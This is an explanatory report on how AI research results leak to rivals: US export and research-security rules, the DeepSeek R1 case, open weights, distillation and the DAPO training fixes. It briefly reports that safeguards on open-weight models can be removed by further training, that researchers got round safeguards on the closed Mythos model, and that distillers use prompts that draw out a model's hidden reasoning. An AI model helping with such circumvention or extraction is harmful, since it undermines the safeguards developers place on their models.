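# What can leak from open AI research when results are published

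## What AI researchers publish and what US rules leave open

Research security refers to measures that stop foreign governments from misappropriating research or covertly influencing it. In the United States, these measures apply mostly to federally funded basic and applied research. The Congressional Research Service notes in *Federal Research Security Policies* (2025) that scientists normally publish the results of such research. AI researchers post much of their work online, and many companies let anyone download their trained models, so a foreign rival can study both without stealing anything. Whether anything is left to protect depends first on what an AI result includes.

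### The parts of an AI result

For a language model that solves hard mathematics problems, the paper describes the method and reports how well it worked. The code is the software that prepared the data, ran the training and scored the answers. The data are the texts and worked problems the model learned from. The weights are the learned numbers, often billions of them, and anyone who has them can run the model with a fairly short program. The training recipe is the full set of choices that produced those weights: the data mixture, the settings, the order of the stages, the design of the rewards, and the fixes engineers made when a run went wrong. Compute is the computing power used to train, test and run the model.

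Papers, code, data and weights are files, which cost almost nothing to copy. A recipe is partly in files and partly in people's heads. Compute is machinery and electricity, so researchers can't publish it.

How much of this reaches the public depends on who did the work. The pattern below is rough, and many groups don't follow it.

| Part | University group | Company with open weights | Company with closed models |
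|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | Nearly always | Usually a technical report | Selectively, often with more on test scores than on method |
| Code | Often, including training code | Code to run the model, less often to train it | Seldom for its main models |
| Data | Often, where licences allow | Seldom | Almost never |
| Weights | Often | Yes | No; customers send queries to the company's servers |
| Training recipe | In good part | In outline | Very little |
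| Compute | Cannot be posted; the paper may give the amount | Cannot be posted; the report may give the amount | Cannot be posted; the company seldom gives the amount |

A company can belong in different columns for different models. University groups look the most open here, but they can rarely afford to train the largest models, so the fullest releases tend to be of smaller ones.

Open weights may therefore not be enough to rebuild a model from scratch, although anyone who downloads them can run and alter the model. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) note in *Beyond the Binary* that developers cannot recall an open-weight model once it is released, and that users can get around its built-in safeguards by training it further.

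### The Corson panel

The US policy of leaving published research alone goes back to the early 1980s, when officials in Washington feared that the Soviet Union was building its military strength on American science. Richard DeLauer, a senior Pentagon official, and Frank Press, the president of the National Academy of Sciences, set up a panel under Dale Corson of Cornell University to look into the problem. JASON's *Safeguarding the Research Enterprise* (2024), a study by a group of scientists who advise the US government, tells this history because the same argument is now being made about China.

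The panel published its conclusions as the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982). It agreed that a great deal of American technology was reaching the Soviet Union, much of it relevant to weapons. But it found that universities and open scientific communication accounted for very little of the loss, and it doubted that the Soviets could soon turn the scientific part into direct military gains. It then sorted university research into three categories. For by far the largest share, the benefits of complete openness outweighed any near-term military benefit to the Soviets. Some research clearly called for classification. Between the two lay a small "gray area" where limited restrictions might make sense. The panel wanted no restriction of any kind on a piece of research unless it involved a technology that met all four of these conditions:

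1. The technology is developing rapidly, and little time passes between basic science and application.
2. It has identifiable direct military applications, or it has both civilian and military uses and involves production techniques.
3. Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
4. The United States is the only source, or the other possible sources are friendly countries with equally secure controls.

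The panel allowed few restrictions even in the gray area. The government could bar nationals of designated countries from working directly on a project, but not from the campus or the classroom. It could also ask to see certain manuscripts when they went to the publisher and had 60 days to seek changes, but the university kept the right to publish.

AI easily meets the first condition, and much of it probably meets the second, but the fourth is hard to meet. Cole Donovan, who used to run research security policy at the White House science office, cites an Australian finding that Chinese institutions lead in 57 of 64 critical technology fields (Donovan 2026, in *Protecting America's S&T Ecosystem*). That count covers technology broadly rather than any particular AI method, but it suggests that an American laboratory can now seldom assume it is the only source of a technology.

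The panel preferred "security by accomplishment" to "security by secrecy". It argued that controls would slow American research and the training of American engineers, and that they would not work for long because information leaked through many channels that universities could not police.

### The 1985 directive

President Reagan turned much of this into policy on 21 September 1985 with National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). The directive, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), defines fundamental research as basic and applied research in science and engineering whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly. It distinguishes this from proprietary research and from industrial development, design and production, whose results ordinarily stay restricted.

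The products of fundamental research are to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". Where national security requires control over federally funded work at universities and laboratories, classification is the means of control. The funding agency must decide whether to classify the work before it awards a grant, and review its grants periodically after that. It may not otherwise restrict how scientists conduct or report unclassified fundamental research, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes".

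So the directive more or less treats research as either classified or open, with no room for the Corson panel's gray area unless a statute creates one. The exception for statutes leaves room for export control law, among others. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, a commentary from the period, described a loophole in the directive and its cover memorandum that could let the administration tighten control again.

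A bigger practical difficulty is that some of the agencies cannot classify research themselves. Only officials with "original classification authority" can decide that new information is secret. According to Donovan, nobody at the National Science Foundation or the National Institutes of Health holds that authority, even at the Secret level. The two agencies can refer a case to another agency, but people in the system told Donovan that this almost never happens. Research they fund may therefore often be unclassified only because nobody with the authority to classify it has looked at it.

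The directive also does not address research that companies fund themselves, which includes most work on the largest AI models. It has lasted well for the research it does cover, and JASON judged in 2024 that its principles remain valid. The newer rules, under a 2021 presidential memorandum (NSPM-33) and the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, focus more on researchers' foreign ties and conduct than on the information itself.

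### What the export rules exempt

Companies fall under the Export Administration Regulations. Under these rules, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security licenses exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. "Technology" means information needed to develop, produce or use something. According to the Harvard Law Review, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States may count as an export to that person's home country. Lawyers call this a deemed export. Taken alone, these rules could cover almost any conversation in an American AI laboratory.

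Two exemptions prevent that. The first is for published information. Under the eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, as of August 2026, unclassified technology or software is no longer subject to the regulations once someone has made it available to the public without restricting its further spread. Posting it on an open website or handing it out at a conference that the interested public can attend is enough. The exemption also lets a researcher send a manuscript, dataset or algorithm to foreign co-authors, editors or reviewers before publication, provided the intention is to make it public if the journal or conference accepts it. It has exceptions for certain encryption software and computer files for making guns.

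The second exemption covers technology that comes out of fundamental research, if the researchers intend to publish it and are free to do so (§ 734.8, Bureau of Industry and Security, *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*). The technology remains exempt if a sponsor checks the manuscript for its own proprietary information, or if publication is briefly delayed to protect a patent. The section does not cover controlled technology that someone brings in from outside for the research.

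What decides the matter is the researchers' intention, whatever the subject. A note to § 734.8 makes this plain: if a university or company decides to keep part of its results restricted or proprietary, that part can become subject to the regulations. The same training technique may be free of export law in a group that means to publish it and subject to export law in a company that does not. (Being subject to the regulations is a long way from needing a licence, which depends on what the item is, where it is going and who will use it.)

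### Model weights

Section 734.7 has no separate rule for model weights, so weights that a developer posts for anyone to download appear to be as free of export controls as a posted paper. A licence that limits who can pass them on might weaken that reading.

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips and created a new control, 4E091, on the weights of certain advanced closed-weight models. The control did not apply to open weights because, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, nobody can in practice contain weights after publication.

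The control never had any effect. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. A year later the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, decided that this announcement was a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress, and the law firm Pillsbury concluded that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in force. Commerce formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists 4E091 among the rescinded provisions.

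On 12 June 2026 Commerce sent Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person anywhere could access two closed models, Mythos and Fable. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. According to public accounts, Commerce was worried that researchers had found a way around the safeguards on the models' ability to find and exploit unknown software flaws. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Two weeks later Commerce let a group of trusted partners use Mythos without a licence. It later dropped the requirement altogether in a statement by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

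Lawyers at Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), found that the letter was the first time Commerce had treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. They found it was also the first time Commerce had treated remote access as an export. Three of the department's own advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, had suggested that it was not one.

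At the end of 2026, no export classification names model weights, and published weights can be exported freely. The protection of closed weights depends on their owners' security and on whether Commerce writes another letter. Any broader licensing scheme would also raise a constitutional question the courts have not settled, which is whether weights are a form of speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that such a scheme should carry free-speech protections even if they are not.

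### Donovan's objection, and what stays behind

The aims of research security don't match what the law lets scientists do. Donovan calls it incoherent to want information to be both public and out of the Chinese government's reach, and thinks the US government should either classify information or accept that China will read it too. Donovan thinks most applied research would be worse off if access to it were restricted, and objects to categories between classified and open, in particular controlled unclassified information (CUI), which is not secret but which the government wants kept from wide release. Donovan argues that by controlling this information, the government has already taken it out of fundamental research.

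The argument seems right for any single piece of information, because a paper posted online can't be open to readers at Stanford and closed to readers in Beijing. But an AI result has several pieces, and posting one does not release the others. Donovan supports the argument by citing an earlier JASON study, which said that nobody can control the "general nature" of the knowledge that fundamental research produces, but it may be possible to control the details.

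One of Donovan's own stories supports this. During the Manhattan Project, the plant at Oak Ridge was separating uranium while the scientists who understood the physics worked at Los Alamos, and secrecy kept the two groups apart. Oak Ridge had trouble with production until Richard Feynman and others persuaded the government to let them share what they knew. Donovan tells the story to show the harm secrecy can do, but it also shows that people with the equipment and the instructions can get stuck without an explanation. A rival with a published paper may be in much the same position.

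Researchers can publish evidence that an AI method works while leaving out most of the details and keeping their training code and data. They also have know-how that the paper doesn't record. In 1982 the Corson panel was already uneasy about the "know-how" that foreign visitors gained from long participation in American projects. Early access is another advantage, since whoever sees a result months before publication has those months to use it, although § 734.7 lets authors send drafts abroad quite freely. A reader of the paper also still needs compute, and the US government has been adding controls on compute while dropping the one on weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the same rule that ended the Diffusion Rule, requires licences for advanced chips bound for data centres that supply large amounts of computing power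 to Chinese companies.

A company loses little by withholding details, because it already has commercial reasons to do so. But if a university group restricts a recipe, the recipe may lose the fundamental research exemption, and the group then has to ask whether showing it to a foreign doctoral student in the same building would count as an export.

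## What a paper or a released model gives away by itself

Rivals can benefit from a paper or a set of weights without a full account of the work. Some of the most useful information in a release takes only a sentence or two to state.

### Ideas, evidence and dead ends

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a paper about R1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers a hard question. The central idea is short. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning, which meant giving a language model mathematics and programming problems whose answers software could check, letting it make many attempts at each, and adjusting it to make the successful kinds of attempt more likely. Once someone has explained the idea, any competent engineer can take it to another company. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for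 RAND, argues that many algorithmic insights are valuable because they are compact and widely used, and that these same qualities make them hard to guard.

Evidence that an idea works may be worth more to a rival than the idea itself, because most laboratories have more ideas than they can afford to test. DeepSeek reported that one version of the model, which learned from rewards alone without worked examples of reasoning, went from about 16% to 71% on AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition. Anyone who had wondered whether such simple rewards would be enough could now learn the answer without paying for the experiment.

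The paper also briefly described two methods that hadn't worked. DeepSeek had tried grading each step of the model's reasoning instead of only the final answer, and had tried a search method used in game-playing programs, but it gave up on both. Many outsiders had guessed that OpenAI was using one or the other, so the passage probably saved some of them a lot of work, though DeepSeek added that its own failure didn't prove the methods useless. DeepSeek didn't release the training data or the training code, so outside groups still had a lot to work out when they tried to reproduce the result.

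### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

An announcement can help rivals even if it explains nothing, because it shows that a result is possible. This existence proof can justify funding work that rivals would otherwise reject. Suppose a project costs $10 million and would be worth $50 million if it worked. At a one-in-ten chance of success, the expected return is $5 million, so a sensible manager turns it down. If another company then achieves the result without revealing its method, the manager may raise the chance to one in two. The expected return is now $25 million, and the project goes ahead.

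Epoch AI, in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), calls this a "four minute mile" effect, after the running record that others matched soon after one runner set it. One of its examples is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months, with little public information.

The best-known case in AI is OpenAI's o1, the first of the "reasoning" models, released in preview on 12 September 2024. OpenAI disclosed that it had used reinforcement learning to train the model to think at length before answering. It published test scores, a few sample transcripts, and charts in which accuracy rose steadily with more of this training and with more thinking time per question. It did not disclose the algorithm, the data or the model's size. It showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning, partly, it said, to protect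 its competitive advantage. Rivals could still learn from the announcement that such a model was possible, which family of methods to try, and that more computation would improve the results.

DeepSeek showed a preview of its own reasoning model on 20 November 2024. It released R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days after o1-preview, along with the paper and weights that anyone could use commercially.

People have explained the short gap in different ways. One explanation is that o1 showed such a model could be built, which would also explain why several other laboratories followed within months. Another is that DeepSeek was already close to building one. It had published the reinforcement learning algorithm behind R1 in February 2024, seven months before o1, in a paper on mathematical reasoning. Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, an essay on a later Chinese model, describes R1 as the work of a laboratory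 that changed direction extremely quickly.

US officials have preferred a third explanation, that DeepSeek trained on OpenAI's outputs. According to Just Security, Microsoft's security researchers had seen people with alleged links to DeepSeek pulling large amounts of data out of OpenAI's service in 2024, and David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, spoke of "substantial evidence" when R1 came out. Mahmood noted in written testimony to the House select committee on China that V3, the model DeepSeek built R1 from, often identified itself as ChatGPT. This suggests V3 was trained on OpenAI's outputs, but it could have learned this from the open web, which was full of ChatGPT's writing by then. DeepSeek later denied that it had trained R1 on reasoning from OpenAI's models.

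Distillation does not easily explain the central result. OpenAI hid o1's reasoning, the part most useful to a copier, and Mahmood's own estimate is that DeepSeek's early efforts yielded only a few thousand samples. The version of R1 that learned from rewards alone used no reasoning examples, and outside groups later got a similar effect on small models. OpenAI's outputs may well have improved V3 or smoothed R1's answers, but knowing that a model like o1 was possible, together with DeepSeek's own preparation, seems enough to explain most of the speed.

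The gap may also have been longer than 130 days. On the tasks that *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* compared, R1 did not quite reach o1's level, and neither did an improved version in May 2025. DeepSeek had built the same kind of model as OpenAI and matched many of o1's scores, but not all of its ability.

### Whether readers could have found it anyway

If DeepSeek was going to build a reasoning model anyway, OpenAI lost only some lead time through its announcement. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) judge whether a publication does harm by first asking whether others would have gained the knowledge without it. They were writing about misuse, such as using a text generator to produce fake news, but their reasoning applies to rival states with little change.

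"The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge" argues that what a reader gains from a publication depends partly on whether they would have obtained the knowledge without it, which the paper calls counterfactual possession. The reader might discover it independently, get it from others who already have it, or wait for another group to publish. The gain also depends on whether the reader can absorb and apply the knowledge, since using a paper may require a large investment in equipment and further know-how. The people who gain most are therefore in a "Goldilocks zone", where they are skilled enough to apply the result but not skilled enough to have found it.

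DeepSeek already had the algorithm, the engineers and the chips in 2024, so the release of o1 probably saved it months rather than years. The R1 paper then helped a larger group of companies that could train a big model but had no working method for making it reason.

Shevlane and Dafoe reject the popular argument that publishing does no harm because somebody else will soon publish the same thing. If every group reasons this way, everything gets published. They suggest that researchers instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to follow. This advice is sound for a research community but harder for a government to apply, because Washington can set policy for American laboratories but has no say over what DeepSeek posts from Hangzhou. A state worried about rivals therefore has to consider how likely a foreign group is to publish the same thing. The Corson panel's fourth condition,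 about other sources of a technology, had the same purpose.

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator, but withheld the weights of the larger versions because it feared misuse. Two master's students at Brown University replicated the model and published their version to show that a malicious group could easily have done the same.

AI models now make it easier to absorb technical publications. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its research, includes an October 2026 test in which the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Developers had published the fixes but not yet sent them to users. Software fixes are a special case because each one shows where a flaw is. But the result suggests that readers who could once have done little with a technical publication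 may now need only a good model and some money to use it.

### What open weights reveal and what they allow

People who download a model's weights have much less to work out than readers of a paper, because they get the finished model. The files that come with the weights describe the architecture, including the number of layers, their width, and how the model divides its work among specialised parts. R1 has 671 billion learned numbers and uses about 37 billion of them at each step. People can also find out what the model can really do by testing it on their own questions as often as they like, without the developer watching. A company that sells access to a closed model, by contrast, sees every query and can cut a customer off.

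Weights also give away some of how the developer trained the model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that weights can reveal some of the algorithmic innovations behind them. The model's vocabulary hints at which languages the developer cared about, and V3's tendency to call itself ChatGPT was a clue to what its training data contained.

A model's weights don't give away the full training recipe, because nobody can run the training backwards. In the Harvard lecture *Open Language Models*, the researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) keeps the term "open source" for models released with their training data and code, not just their weights, such as the OLMo models from the American institute Ai2. Such releases are rare among well-known models. For *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the standard definition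 of open-source AI requires.

A rival can still do a lot with the weights alone. The most common use is fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on a small set of examples so that it does a particular job. In November 2024 Reuters reported on a paper from that June by Chinese researchers, some of them at institutes under the People's Liberation Army's main research academy. They had fine-tuned an early 13-billion-parameter version of Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, to make ChatBIT, a chatbot for military questions. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Meta had no practical way to enforce it in Beijing.

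The case proves that weights reach military researchers despite licences, but it offers little evidence of their military value. The researchers used about 100,000 military dialogue records, which a Meta executive dismissed as a drop in the ocean, and they didn't say whether anyone had put ChatBIT into service. Meta's release spared them the expensive step of teaching a model language, but by late 2024 they could also have started from a good Chinese open model.

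Prominent US developers now also build products on Chinese open models, Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*.

### How capability leaks from closed models

A company that publishes neither paper nor weights still has to let customers use its model if it wants to sell it, and the answers customers get are themselves good training material. Distillation turns those answers into another model. The word originally meant something narrower. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* traces it to a 2015 method in which a "student" model learns to match the probabilities that a "teacher" gives to every possible next word. With open weights anyone can read off those probabilities. A customer of a closed model usually gets only text, and has to proceed roughly like this:

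1. Open accounts with the provider, or go through resellers if the provider doesn't serve the country.
2. Write a large number of prompts in the areas where the student is weak, such as programming or mathematics.
3. Collect the teacher's answers, with as much of the reasoning as possible.
4. Discard the wrong and badly written ones, and perhaps translate or rewrite the rest.
5. Train the student to predict the remaining answers word by word.
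6. Continue with reinforcement learning, in which the student learns from its own attempts.

Training a model on another model's answers can take few resources. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other records for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which AsiaOne carried. In one, a November 2024 paper from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, researchers selected about 5,000 answers from o1, used a smaller OpenAI model to translate them, and trained a version of Alibaba's Qwen on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages.

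Commercial efforts are much larger. In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert estimates that datasets for the fifth step typically contain around a million prompts. The third step is the hardest because providers hide the model's full reasoning, and Lambert thinks answers without it make poor training data for this purpose. Distillers have therefore looked for prompts that get the model to write out its reasoning.

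DeepSeek published the clearest evidence of how much a model can learn from another model's outputs. It trained several small Qwen models on R1's outputs, and Epoch AI compared their results on MATH, a set of competition-style math problems, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Numbers in use at each step | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
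| Student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Even a very small student model keeps almost all of its teacher's ability in easier mathematics, but it loses much more in harder mathematics and science. DeepSeek also had its own model's full reasoning, which an outsider distilling a closed model would not have. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the compute a company needs severalfold across a broad range of skills, but probably not tenfold, which is about the size of the compute gap between many Chinese companies and the American leaders. The student also still needs its own reinforcement learning, and its scores on popular tests may overstate its ability.

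Distillation leaks the teacher model's capability. The distiller doesn't learn its architecture, data or training method, and will have to distill again when a better model comes out.

### The advisory of September 2026

American complaints about distillation grew through 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic accused Chinese companies of it early in the year, and in April the White House official Michael Kratsios described "industrial-scale" campaigns, as Axios reported in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Mahmood cites Anthropic's count of over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, including more than 13 million exchanges by the Chinese developer MiniMax.

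On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory that named six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports the agencies' allegations that Moonshot had taken millions of exchanges from Claude and GPT models for its Kimi series, and that Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens (word fragments) by the middle of the year. The agencies described fake accounts, resellers that strip out identifying details, and prompts that ask a model to narrate the reasoning behind an answer it has just given. They also suggested that providers quietly alter their answers to suspected distillers, which would give worse answers to honest customers suspected by mistake.

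CyberScoop quotes the agencies as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy. They were more careful about the Chinese state, writing only that the campaigns went on "likely with Chinese government awareness". They also accepted that distillation is a legitimate technique in AI research, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*.

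A spokesman for China's embassy called the allegations an attack on the country's AI development. A US official told Reuters that, in talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese regulators had defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but promised nothing specific. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' outputs to build competing models. But in *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026), a Chinese compliance specialist told Caixin Global that neither US nor Chinese law defines distillation clearly enough to support a lawsuit.

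The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap with American ones. The US official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All of them have an interest in their answer. The numbers of exchanges and accounts measure how much the companies took, but not how much it helped. Measuring that would require training the same model with and without the American outputs, and no such comparison for a leading Chinese model appears to be public.

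Release dates can help a little in estimating how much a model relied on distillation. According to Caixin Global, US officials allege that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 came out in early June 2026 and Kimi K3 in July, so Moonshot had about seven weeks at most, and Anthropic had switched Fable off for part of that time. Fable's answers could have improved the last stages of Kimi K3's training, where distillation has most of its effect, but they can't have been the main basis of the model. Interconnects judges from Kimi K3's performance that distillation contributed relatively little at most. The agencies' word "core" looks too strong for this model, though older Claude and GPT outputs may also have been used to train it.

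### How far open models are behind

If these leaks matter, we might expect them to affect the gap between closed models and the best open ones, most of which are Chinese. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this gap by taking an open model's score on a combined index and counting the days since a publicly available closed model first reached that score. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

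Other estimates of how far open models lag behind the frontier differ. Epoch AI put the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months in October 2026, and the overall lag at four months in May. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, puts the cybersecurity lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on those with public questions but eight to ten on those with private ones. Developers can train towards public questions, deliberately or not, so the public benchmarks probably make open models look better than they are.

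As scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, all these figures measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. The follower may need longer than that to reach the leader's current level. The figures also count only models that the public can use. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, in which case their real lead is longer.

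The gap gives a rough limit on how long a closed model's capability stays exclusive, currently somewhere between three and ten months, however others catch up. It doesn't show how much of the catching up came from leaks, because a developer that read every paper and distilled every model could show the same gap as one that worked everything out alone.

A very short gap between two models' releases may even be evidence against copying. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1, the model whose score it matched. If a large training run takes about three months, as in Epoch AI's illustration, Moonshot must have started before Fable 5.1 was on sale. It could have added Fable 5.1's answers near the end, and it surely learned from earlier models and papers, but most of the work was under way before it could copy Fable 5.1. Amazon could read the same papers, faced no export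 controls on its chips and had many of the world's best AI engineers nearby to hire, yet its model was still about three months further behind than Moonshot's.

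## Training recipes that papers leave out

A better training recipe may explain part of Moonshot's lead over Amazon. A recipe for a large model contains a huge number of small, mostly dull decisions. A paper has room for only some of them, even when the researchers want to share everything.

### The stages of a reasoning model

DeepSeek described how it trained R1 more openly than most companies would have. It started from V3, a general language model, and fine-tuned it on a few thousand long worked solutions so that its reasoning would be readable. It then used reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The resulting model generated many solutions, and DeepSeek kept the good ones. It mixed these with examples of ordinary writing and question answering, then fine-tuned the original V3 on the mix. A last round of reinforcement learning made the model more helpful and less likely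 to do harm.

Engineers had to make choices at every stage, and DeepSeek's reports on V3 and R1 covered only some of them.

| Stage | Choices | What DeepSeek reported | What it left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining (V3) | Which texts to use, in what proportions, how strictly to filter them | Architecture, 14.8 trillion tokens of text, main settings | The sources of the text and their proportions |
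| Worked solutions | How many, how long, who writes them | "Thousands", and the general ways of collecting them | The solutions and their exact number |
| Reinforcement learning on problems | Which problems, how many attempts at each, how long an answer may run, when to stop | The algorithm and the kinds of reward | The problems and most of the settings |
| Fine-tuning on selected answers | Which answers to keep, how much other material to add | About 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 others | The examples |
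| Final reinforcement learning | How to balance correct answers against what users prefer | An outline | The prompts and the models that scored the answers |

These gaps are hard to fill by reasoning alone. Engineers usually have to train models and look at the results to find a workable value for even a seemingly minor setting, such as the limit on answer length. If the limit is too low, it cuts off long arguments, and if it is too high, the company pays for a lot of rambling.

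### DAPO and the missing 17 points

On 17 March 2025, eight weeks after R1 came out, a team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University published *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang et al., 2025), which gives a rough measurement of how much such gaps can matter. The team used DeepSeek's published algorithm to train Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba that had not yet learned to reason at length. It scored 30% on the 2024 AIME, while DeepSeek had reported 47% from its own reinforcement learning on the same model. (R1, a far larger model with more stages of training, scored about 80%.) After fixing problems in their training method, Yu and colleagues reached 50% in half as many training steps as DeepSeek had used.

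DeepSeek's algorithm is called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The model writes a group of answers to each problem, 16 in this experiment, and a program gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. The algorithm then works out each answer's "advantage" over the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

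If 4 of the 16 answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the tokens in the right answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely.

The team found that the plain version of this algorithm went wrong in several ways. They made these repairs one after another, and the score rose each time:

1. They ignored answers that ran into the length limit (30 to 36). The plain version cut such answers off and punished them, even when the reasoning had been sound up to that point.
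2. They loosened the limit on how much one update can raise a token's probability, from 20% to 28% (36 to 38). A token with a probability of 0.9 never meets this limit, but one at 0.01 could only rise to 0.012. Unusual lines of reasoning therefore had little chance to grow, and the model's answers to a problem became nearly identical.
3. They added a penalty for very long answers that grew gradually between 16,384 and 20,480 tokens (38 to 41).
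4. They gave every token the same weight (41 to 42). The plain version gave every answer the same weight, so a token in a 10,000-token answer counted a tenth as much as one in a 1,000-token answer. The model learned too little from good long answers, and long stretches of gibberish went almost unpunished.
5. They threw out problems that the model always or never solved, and drew new ones until the batch was full (42 to 50). If all 16 answers are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. As the model improved, this wasted more and more of each batch.

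The team also had to prepare the problems. A program can easily misjudge an answer such as 11 − 2√6, so they had a language model rewrite each question to ask for a whole number. For this example, the new question asks for the sum of 11, 2 and 6. The team released the finished set of about 17,000 problems along with the training code.

The gain from each repair depends on the order in which the team added them, and the last one might have looked smaller if it had come first. The AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the difference between 47% and 50% is about one problem. DeepSeek used its own problems and twice as many steps, which could account for some of the 17-point gap between its run and the plain version. No one outside DeepSeek knows whether its engineers had made the same repairs. Still, the experiment shows that a well-equipped team could follow the published method and fall far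 short at first. Yu and colleagues cite seven other papers whose authors had similar trouble, and suspect that the R1 paper left out critical details.

It also shows that the team could make up the shortfall within eight weeks. Others did so at about the same time, evidently by more than one route. Open-Reasoner-Zero, a project at the Chinese company StepFun, used an older algorithm than GRPO and very simple rewards, and slightly beat DeepSeek's 47% on the same Qwen model in roughly a tenth of the steps. ByteDance reached 60% with another method, VAPO, in April 2025. By September, when DeepSeek published a longer account of R1 in *Nature* with much more detail on its data and settings, outside groups had long since beaten that run's score. Two months later, Ai2 trained its Olmo 3 models with a version of GRPO that included several of the DAPO fixes.

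### Why small secrets are hard to guard

The looser limit in the second repair is a good example of what RAND calls an algorithmic insight. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define these insights as new techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve an AI system's efficiency, performance or other desirable features. The definition excludes weights, raw datasets, compute and general knowledge that is already public. It therefore covers a rule for choosing training texts but not the texts themselves.

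The study sorts insights by when developers use them. Pretraining and training-time insights include new architectures and better ways of cleaning data. Post-training insights, such as the DAPO repairs, improve a model that has already learned from a large body of text, usually at low cost. Inference and deployment insights make a finished model faster, cheaper or more capable, for example by storing its numbers less precisely or giving it better instructions.

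Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also list six properties of an insight. Size, access, medium and observability affect how easily it can leak, and transferability and shelf life affect how much a rival would want it. The table applies them to the looser limit and to a company's whole system for training a model.

| Property | What it means | The 28% limit | A whole training system |
|---|---|---|---|
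| Size | How much information it contains | One number and a sentence of explanation | Tens of thousands of lines of code |
| Access | Who needs it to do their job | Anyone who sets up the training runs | Many teams, few of which need all of it |
| Medium | Where it is kept | A settings file and people's memories | Code, documents and many people's memories |
| Observability | Whether outsiders can detect it | Hardly at all | Partly, from the model's speed, answers or weights |
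| Transferability | How well it works elsewhere | Well, for similar training methods | Less well, because it is built around the company's data and hardware |
| Shelf life | How long it stays valuable | Weeks or months | Longer for the system, though its parts go out of date |

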